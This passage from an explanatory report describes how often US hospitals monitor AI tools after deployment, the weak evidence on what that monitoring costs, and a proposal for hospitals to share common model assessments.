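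Hospitals currently fall well short of the combined scheme. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* reports that 58.1% of a national sample of US hospitals monitored AI after introducing it in 2024, and that most of those had no continuous check for declining performance. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* puts the share that monitor their AI at 79% among hospitals that use predictive AI. The two figures probably differ because the lower one includes hospitals without such tools. *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch* (Digital Health Insights, 2026) found that almost all health systems now review AI tools before launch, but that it is less clear who checks them eighteen months later.

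Nobody has good figures for what closing this gap would cost. *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* found better evidence that work continues after launch than of how much that work costs, and could not combine the studies into one estimate. In one controlled German study, staff did not spend significantly more effort reviewing the AI's work. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* reports that direct evidence on monitoring AI in live clinical use comes from only a few studies, mostly in rich countries and weighted towards radiology.

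Sharing the work would save time. If 200 hospitals use the same model and each spends 57 hours on a full assessment, they spend 11,400 hours in total, much of it on the same questions. The supplier or a regional health authority could run the common tests once for each version and publish the results. Each hospital would still have to check its own tools, patients and staff, because nobody else can see how they work together.
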